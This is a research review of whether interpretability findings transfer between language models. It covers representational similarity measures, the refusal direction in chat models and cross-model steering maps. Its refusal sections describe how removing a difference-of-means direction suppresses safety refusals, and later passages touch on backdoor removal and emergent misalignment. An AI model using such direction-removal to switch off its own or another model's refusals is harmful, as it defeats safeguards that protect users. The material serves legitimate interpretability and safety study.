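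Most features in the exclusive parts of the dictionary did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The size of those parts is fixed in advance, so training can fill them even if the models have fewer real differences than the parts have room for. The results also varied across three runs with the same settings but different seeds. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three, while the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese features each appeared in two.

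A feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model has the concept. Llama can presumably describe the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for agreeing with the party, with no linear counterpart in Llama. That direction could come from Qwen's original training data or from later training on how to answer, and their method does not distinguish between the two.

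## Do representations become more alike as models grow?

Comparisons of features depend on the dictionaries researchers train, which can differ even for a single model. Researchers can avoid dictionaries by comparing whole layers. They give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. If larger models match more closely on this measure, older findings might become easier to reuse, because each new model would represent text much as the last one did.

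### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to the images and text. The hypothesis is a form of strong universality, with the added claims that scale drives the convergence and that the world determines what the networks converge on.

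They gave three reasons to expect convergence with scale:

- A representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will work.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it.
- Training favors simple solutions, and this bias is stronger in larger models, so they are less likely to settle on different complicated ones.

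Even if all three are right, they don't guarantee that models will converge on a single representation. More tasks leave fewer good representations, but several of those could still be equally good, as different frequencies are in clock arithmetic.

Huh and colleagues also derived convergence mathematically for an idealized world, in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event and a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. For observations a and b, the inner product of the model's vectors f(a) and f(b) approaches

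⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. It depends only on the underlying events, so a model of images and a model of text would have the same inner products. Real data don't meet the one-to-one condition, because many images fit the same caption and some sentences, such as a statement of belief in free speech, have no obvious image. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't cover these cases.

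"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models in its main experiment. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the vision models about which items were similar. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. It also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations.

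### Two measures and what they ignore

The main measure in these experiments was the overlap of nearest neighbors. For each item i, it finds the k items closest to i in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists, then averages over all n items:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. Suppose a photograph of a steam train has ten nearest images, and its caption has ten nearest captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the item scores 0.3.

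Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses every pair of items. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row for each item and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to listing the inner products between all pairs of items in each model and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and 0 means that no activation in one model correlates with any activation in the other.

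Rotating the activation space or changing its overall scale doesn't affect either measure, so both can compare models with different widths and coordinates. But stretching the space along a single direction can change both scores, so two models can score below 1 even if a linear map would convert one model's activations exactly into the other's.

Neighbor overlap also ignores the distances to the neighbors, their order and everything outside the lists. If the representations of sports articles moved further from those of cooking articles without changing any article's ten nearest neighbors, the overlap would stay the same but CKA could change. CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss differences along other directions. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They considered it too strict for their purpose, since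 the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but it means their main evidence was for agreement about neighbors, while their hypothesis was about the whole representation.

### Similarity that comes from size alone

Larger models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes.

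The first is width, because wider activations are more likely to correlate by accident when the number of inputs is fixed. For unrelated data, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that reached 8 for some models in the image and caption experiment. The second is depth, because researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

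Since bigger models are usually both wider and deeper, a similarity score could rise with size purely by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Compute the score for the true pairs of images and captions, taking the maximum over layers if that is the number the study will report.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole calculation many times.
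3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the true score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 would become about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as the original study. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this experiment. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them, and called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

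The correction may itself distort the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the effective dimension of the activations, roughly the number of directions they use. Among the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum turned a positive trend in CKA (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from the features of each model on its own. When they compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. So it is still unclear whether models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

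### How fine is the agreement?

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, and two models could agree on many of them just by sorting items into the same broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more images and captions. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When the number of neighbors compared grew with the collection, to stay at the closest 1%, the overlap remained stable.

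Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the ten neighbors covering a shorter distance in a larger collection. This explanation is largely compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of the OpenLLaMA language model, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

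Comparisons between language models are more relevant to reusing findings about them than comparisons with vision models. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models descriptions of photographs from 1,000 categories. Within each category, they computed the distances between the descriptions in each model and correlated them across models. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. Language models therefore seem to agree on fine distinctions too, at least for this kind of text. Some of the agreement could come from the wording, since two descriptions that share many words will probably be close together in any language model.

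They also checked whether newer language models have continued to become more like vision models. Of the 55 they tested, they focused on those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on measures closer to text prediction. Because the vision models stayed the same, the leveling off might partly reflect their limits.

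*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison of CKA with neighbor overlap changed two things at once. CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbor overlap is local and ignores them. To separate the two differences, the study adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then calculates the share of links that two models have in common. After calibration, both this share and neighbor overlap were above chance in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

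The researchers then gave each shared link or neighbor a weight that depended on how closely the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. The neighbor score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35% at τ = 0.1, and both fell to about 6% at τ = 0.01. A stricter test will always lower the scores, but the increase with model size also flattened. This flattening supports the study's claim that models converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

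The evidence that global structure becomes more alike is weaker. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbor overlap with k = 1. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but this sharing did not clearly increase with model size.

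### Older and newer language models

Most of these studies compare language with vision, not old language models with new ones. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues compare old and new language models more directly in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024), which now covers 43 models from GPT-2 to Qwen3, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They used about 7,700 artificial sentences that vary in 12 properties, such as the type of relative clause and the choice of verb. For each layer, they estimated how much each property contributes to the distance between the model's representations of two sentences. They count two models as similar if the properties have similar importance in both as the text passes through their layers.

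Release date was the best predictor of similarity, followed by model family. Parameter count mattered less, and the broad type of architecture added little predictive power. For example, one layer of Pythia-6.9B was closer to a layer of Mamba-790M than to a layer of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is more like Pythia in both size and architecture.

Models from the same period may therefore be alike, while a 2025 model may organize sentences differently from a 2019 model. That difference would limit which findings researchers can reuse. But many other things about models changed over the same years. The Mamba and Pythia models compared earlier were trained on the same data, so some of the apparent effect of release date could be due to data. The test sentences also cover only a narrow part of grammar.

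### Agreement before and after the answer

Similarity can also vary within a model. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The main results come from the 91 possible pairs of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test set had 800 problems, divided equally among school mathematics, science questions, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

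Usama and Chang trained a probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

Width can't explain the drop, because a model's residual stream has the same width at every layer. But it is less clear that the drop separates reading a problem from reasoning about it. A probe might predict success by detecting easy problems, well before the model has chosen an answer. Usama and Chang also recorded activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not measure any reasoning that a model does while writing its answer. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

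The high score before the decision is also weak evidence that the models learned the same thing. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang infer that the shared architecture makes networks similar at the start and that training then makes them less similar.

The models were also more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which would predict the most agreement where models represent the world accurately. Mathematics was an exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few ways to do arithmetic correctly, so the models that succeed have to do it similarly, but they did not test this explanation.

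### Shared information that the models may not use

To test whether the shared information affects answers, Usama and Chang applied probes trained on one model to another. In 66% of cases, the probes correctly predicted whether the second model's answer would be right, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that a probe relied on changed just 1.5% of answers, but that test was limited to the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set of problems, each solved by at least ten models, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers.

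This is good evidence that the models make little use of this information, at least in the linear form that the probes detect. But the information was about whether the answer would be right, and a model can choose an answer without using an estimate of its own chance of success. We can therefore learn little from this result about the causal role of other shared information.

Usama and Chang also removed individual attention heads at three depths in six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. They compared ordinary multi-head attention with the grouped-query design described earlier. The table shows the largest effect of removing a single head.

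| Model | Attention design, as they label it | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

Usama and Chang conclude that findings from models with multi-head attention may not transfer to the grouped-query models that are now common. However, their labels for the Qwen models conflict with Venkatesh's study, which attributes the behavior of those models to grouped-query attention. If Venkatesh is right about their design, the grouped-query models in the table range from 20% to 63% and the contrast disappears. Usama and Chang also acknowledge that removing a whole head can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the problem.

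### From similarity to mechanisms

Usama and Chang infer from the drop in CKA that findings about how models process input, such as induction heads and factual recall, should transfer between architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

The circuit studies described earlier don't fit this rule very well. Name mover heads, which act late in GPT-2 small, also appear in GPT-2 medium. Schiffman's matrix linking an early core to a late one worked fairly well when he transferred it between model families. Induction heads recur, as the rule predicts, but models differ in how much they rely on them. Late layers also prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, so their activations could diverge even if the models compute the answer in the same way.

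A low similarity score therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because the mechanism may use only a small part of the activations, as Schiffman's cores did. Nor is a high score enough to establish one. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on labeled photographs, just three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. A mechanism that uses other directions could differ completely between two models and barely change the score. Jalouzot and colleagues note that their own method could likewise give a property little importance even if a small part of the model computes it perfectly.

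After calibration, a high similarity score shows that two models arrange a set of inputs in related ways. This can help researchers decide which layers to compare and whether a map between the models is worth trying. To test whether the similarity matters for behavior, they have to intervene, for example by transferring a direction from one model to the other and measuring its effect.

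## Is refusal controlled by a similar direction in every chat model?

Refusal is a good behavior for testing whether findings transfer between models, because researchers have intervened on it in much the same way in many models. Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold conversations and decline harmful requests. They usually refuse with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in all 13 chat models they tested.

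The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: four Qwen models, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama-2 and two Llama-3. For safety training, developers used preferences between replies for the Gemma and Llama models and fine-tuning on examples for the Qwen and Yi models. The result therefore doesn't depend on one training method.

### How researchers compute the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the instruction ended. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

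r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The details of individual requests mostly average out, which leaves whatever distinguishes the two groups. The calculation gives a different candidate direction at each layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal. They ignored the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal.

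Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold in larger, proprietary or future models.

In any model, two sets of prompts will almost always produce different average activations. The finding recurs in a new model only if intervening on that difference also changes refusal. The vectors don't have to match across models. The next section covers whether one model's direction works in another.

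### Where the direction works, and how strongly

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 chat models from five families. They added it at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, at five strengths from 0.1 to 1.2. A strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the model's typical activation on ordinary text. They counted refusals on 64 harmless prompts by looking for stock refusal phrases.

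For each depth, the table gives the highest refusal rate across all strengths. The working strength is the lowest strength at which the model refused at least half of the harmless prompts. It applies to three quarters of the depth for Qwen2.5-72B and half depth for the other models.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused without intervention | Harmless prompts refused: ¼ depth | ½ depth | ¾ depth | Working strength |
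|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 2% | 50% | 31% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 94% | 58% | 94% | 97% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 5% | 20% | 6% | Not reached |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 56% | 100% | 98% | 0.4 |
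| Gemma-2-27B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 38% | 88% | 41% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.8 |

In 10 of the 11 models, adding the direction at one or more depths made the model refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The exception was Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful prompts without intervention. Its direction still separates harmful from harmless requests on average, but adding it rarely produced a refusal.

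The depth at which the direction works varies a lot between models. At three quarters of Qwen2.5-72B's depth, it made the model refuse every harmless prompt, but anyone who had tried it only at half depth would have concluded that the model had no refusal direction. The differences partly follow model families. The direction had little effect on any of the three Qwen models at a quarter of their depth, but made all three refuse every harmless prompt at three quarters. It had less effect on the three Llama models at three quarters of their depth than at half.

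The earlier study's results are similar. Arditi and colleagues' best directions came from 53% to 78% of the way through the Qwen models, and the 72-billion-parameter model's was again the deepest. In the two Llama-3 models, they came from 31% and 38% of the way through. The depths varied more in Llama-2, at 26%, 44% and 65% for its three sizes. The two studies chose depths by different criteria, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but an older model from the same family seems to be a useful guide to where to look first.

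The working strengths range from 0.1 in Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 in three of the larger models. Arditi and colleagues, who added the difference without rescaling it, also found large variation. On average, adding it made the odds more than 900 to 1 in favor of Gemma 7B opening its reply to a harmless request with a typical refusal word, but about even for Llama-3 70B.

The direction is also harder to separate from other abilities in some models. When Armstrong and colleagues removed it from Gemma-2-27B, all the model's replies became repetitive, so they excluded that model from their main analysis of removal.

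### One direction or several?

The title of the 2024 paper, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction would work. The paper's experiments support only the first claim.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that a model's later layers measure refusal by projecting the activations onto a direction w of length 1, and the model refuses if the result is high enough. Adding another vector v of length 1 at strength α changes the result by

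α(w · v) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Any v at less than 90° to w pushes the model towards refusal. At 60° it needs twice the strength that w would need, but it still works. Researchers could therefore find many directions that induce refusal even if the model used only one.

Later work claims that a model can have many directions that control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for such directions and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and every direction in these cones can control refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues also argued that researchers have to consider nonlinear effects to tell distinct mechanisms from directions that merely overlap, as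 in the example above.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked instead how many directions researchers need to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Adding dimensions up to that number should improve control, both in inducing the behavior and in suppressing it, while adding more should make little difference.

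One study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three and five dimensions. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. Three extraction methods found different directions in Qwen that worked about equally well, and two of the three methods worked in Llama. These results are consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough, and with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that more than one direction works.

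If two research teams find refusal directions that behave differently in two models, the models may differ, or they may have similar sets of refusal directions from which the teams picked different ones. To find out which, the teams would need to measure how much the directions vary within each model, just as comparisons of sparse autoencoders need a baseline from autoencoders trained with different seeds.

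### Refusing for other reasons

Chat models may also decline harmless requests because they lack the information to answer or because a user told them not to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues instructed their two models to refuse everything, including a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals, and even five dimensions extracted specifically for them did not control them reliably. Removing those dimensions barely reduced refusal in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusal but also made many replies incoherent.

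They conclude that instructed refusal has a more complex geometry. But they computed the directions for safety refusals from activations at the end of the request, and those for instructed refusals from activations at the end of the finished reply. By then the refusal is already in the model's context, so the instructed-refusal directions might represent text that contains a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. The five dimensions may have failed for this reason, and not because the geometry is more complex.

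Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide. Each of these has a nearly identical partner that the model should answer. Subtracting the activations on the partners from those on the original prompts gives one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for safety refusals.

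Son and colleagues computed both directions in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in versions of these models that they had trained to refuse for both reasons. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. These higher values are the same result in another form, because a cosine similarity of s implies a projection of √((1 + s)/2), which is 0.92 when s is 0.70.

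A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from the activations was 80–86% accurate on refusals due to lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals due to lack of knowledge was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common, and that their differences become more prominent in later layers.

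The pattern was similar in all three families, and the alignment also appeared in two more recent models. However, the researchers kept only prompts on which all six main models behaved as intended, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out cases where the models disagree about what to refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to 11 kinds of refusal. Each had its own direction, and the directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of them produced a similar trade-off between increasing correct refusals and increasing mistaken ones. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to attribute this to a shared core of refusal features, with other features shaping how the model words each kind of refusal. "The refusal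 direction" is therefore a reasonable name for what controls safety refusals, but it doesn't cover everything that makes a model refuse.

### Diffusion models, reasoning models and newer releases

Most chat models generate one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a reply of blanks and fills them in over several steps. It can also use context in both directions, so its representation of a token near the start of the prompt can include information from the end.

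*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) applied the difference of means to three such models: LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA-8B. Intervening on a single direction strongly changed refusal in both LLaDA models, which otherwise refused almost every harmful request. MMaDA refused only about a quarter of these requests even without intervention, so there was less refusal to change.

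One clear difference from ordinary chat models was that the researchers could also extract an effective direction from tokens before the user's request. A model that reads only from left to right can't have any information about the request at those tokens.

Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B without translating it between the models, and it had no effect. They take this as evidence that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. But an untranslated direction could also have no effect when moved between two ordinary chat models.

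Refusal in diffusion models can also change as the model generates a reply. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked the probability of refusal words at each step in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A refusal signal appeared at some point in 96–100% of cases, whether the final answer was safe or not. In LLaDA, the signal lasted about 21 steps on average when the answer was safe and about 7 when it was unsafe. A direction computed from the prompt alone may not show whether the final answer will be safe.

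Studies of safety refusals in ordinary chat models usually measure activations at or near the end of the prompt. A reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before answering, might start working on a request and switch to refusing partway through, or start refusing and then switch to complying. Researchers would therefore need to compute the refusal direction at several points in the reasoning and test whether each direction affects the final answer.

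*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computed a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that can reason before it answers. It compared requests the model refused with requests it didn't, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning would start, so the paper doesn't show what happens to the direction later.

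Much of the other evidence comes from models that were already old when researchers studied them. All 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues studied date from 2024. Wang, Miehling and colleagues used newer Gemma and Qwen models to write prompts and grade replies, but the two models they steered were also from 2024.

### Shared structure or similar safety training?

The direction may recur because language models tend to represent harmful requests in a similar way, or because developers train chat models to refuse similar requests with similar phrases. Some evidence supports the second explanation. For each model family, Arditi and colleagues could estimate the probability of refusal from just one or two opening tokens of the response. Adding the direction also had the least effect in Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses.

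Evidence for the first comes from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as chat models. Arditi and colleagues took the directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models. They didn't need a map between the models, because a chat model starts from its base model's parameters and largely keeps its coordinates. As in the chat models, the base models' activations were much closer to the direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that the model learns to use it for refusal during safety training.

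This result shows that base models distinguish the two groups of prompts, but not that they have a mechanism for refusing. The harmful prompts were about topics such as fraud and hacking, while the harmless ones asked for a speech or an analysis of a sentence. Any model that represents a text's topic would separate the two groups. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

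Other work suggests that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when tricked into complying. A direction found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts can mix the two, since chat models refuse most harmful prompts and few harmless ones.

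Comparisons between languages also suggest that safety training builds on something more general. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated the prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Within each model, the directions from different languages were nearly parallel, and one computed from English prompts affected refusal in all the others. The direction therefore can't depend on particular English words. But in some languages the models separated harmful from harmless requests poorly and refused less often, so a shared direction doesn't guarantee equally reliable refusals.

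Some of the agreement between studies could come from their prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues drew on the same prompt collections as Arditi and colleagues, and so did Shnaidman and colleagues. Son and colleagues wrote new prompts with closely matched controls and still found a direction for safety refusals in three model families, so the prompts are less likely to explain all of the agreement.

Most plausibly, models learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while learning to predict text, and safety training then connects this distinction to refusing. This would explain why the direction appears in base models and why it has so little effect in Mistral-7B. To test this explanation, researchers would have to intervene on the direction in base models, which Armstrong and colleagues did not do for refusal. A base model may answer a question with another question, so the test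 would need prompts that a refusal could naturally continue, such as a transcript of a conversation with an assistant. If adding the direction made refusals more likely, part of the connection would exist before safety training. If it only made the text more about danger, safety training would probably be what creates the connection.

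## Can a direction found in one model be used in another?

In most of the refusal studies, researchers computed a new direction in each model. Using an older model's direction in a newer one would be a stronger form of transfer, but it requires a map between the two models' activations. Several groups have built such maps since 2025, with mixed results that seem to depend heavily on the text they used to fit them.

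### Carrying a sentiment direction, step by step

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in model A that separates positive reviews from negative ones, and wants to use it in model B. The procedure that Armstrong and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Give A 50 positive and 50 negative reviews and record its residual stream at the last token, three quarters of the way through the layers. The direction is the average for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones.
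2. Run both models on the same unlabeled texts, and record A's and B's activations on each text.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts B's activations from A's.
4. Pass A's activations on the 100 labeled reviews through the map and subtract the averages again. The result is A's direction in B's coordinates.
5. Use the translated direction to classify 500 new reviews in B. Compare its accuracy with that of a direction computed in B and with random directions.

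The map in step 3 comes from ridge regression. Let X and Y hold the activations of A and B, with one row for each text and the average subtracted. Ridge regression picks the matrix W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large entries in W. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so without the penalty a map fitted on a limited number of texts could fit patterns that occur only in those texts. To translate an activation, the researcher subtracts A's average, multiplies by W and adds B's average. Subtracting one translated activation from another cancels the averages, so a direction δ in A becomes δW in B, apart from rescaling.

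Armstrong and colleagues use three controls, each the same length as the real direction: a random direction in B, a random direction perpendicular to B's own direction, and a random direction from A passed through the map. The last control tests whether the map would turn any direction into one that works.

For steering and for answering questions, they report recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

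E_0 is the result without a direction, E_native is the result with B's own direction, and E_carried is the result with the translated direction. If B refuses 2% of harmless prompts without a direction, 52% with its own and 27% with the translated one, recovery is 50%. The sentiment results are given as accuracy instead, because the recovery ratio becomes unstable when B's own direction is barely better than guessing.

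On average, the models' own sentiment directions were 89.5% accurate. Directions passed through a map fitted on ordinary questions were 81.7% accurate. Adding 256 unlabeled reviews to the texts used to fit the map raised accuracy to 89.6%. Random directions passed through the map were 47.5% accurate, close to guessing.

### The earlier record

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used fitted maps to transfer steering vectors from one model to another for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior). The transferred vectors predictably changed the target models' outputs. According to Armstrong and colleagues, these models had at most 3 billion parameters and the maps were fitted on each task's own data, so the study does not show whether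 a map fitted on general text would have worked.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) argue that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, each may represent text in its own part of a common space, so a linear map should carry directions from one to the other. They moved vectors from smaller to larger models in the same family. With a vector about dogs from Gemma-2B, for example, Gemma-9B continued a sentence about religion with a remark about a dog-catcher. The hypothesis doesn't cover models from different developers, which usually differ in both tokenizer and data.

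Some directions transfer poorly even between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors for pairs of languages. For Bulgarian and English, Gemma-2-2B's own vector reached 31% accuracy, but one transferred from Gemma-2-9B reached 1%. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages more common in web text tended to transfer better.

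Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, tested steering between models with different architectures. According to Armstrong and colleagues, steering transferred for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Agarwal measured how often steering succeeded at a chosen strength, and such figures may not hold at other strengths. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared a direction's effect on the same model in ordinary chat and as an agent with tools. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Pinto did not carry directions between models, but recovery is also a ratio of effects, so it may vary with strength too.

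The most discouraging result comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Syed measured one symptom by counting how many replies to 115 non-coding prompts contained code or referred to insecure code. The misalignment direction was the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it.

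Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 replies. Syed then transferred directions between all 12 ordered pairs of models, and six of the transfers reduced the count by 13 to 46. The direction from Qwen lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33, nearly as much as Llama's own direction did. These reductions alone don't show that the directions work across models, because random or perpendicular directions of the same length did about as well, and none of the six transfers passed all the controls.

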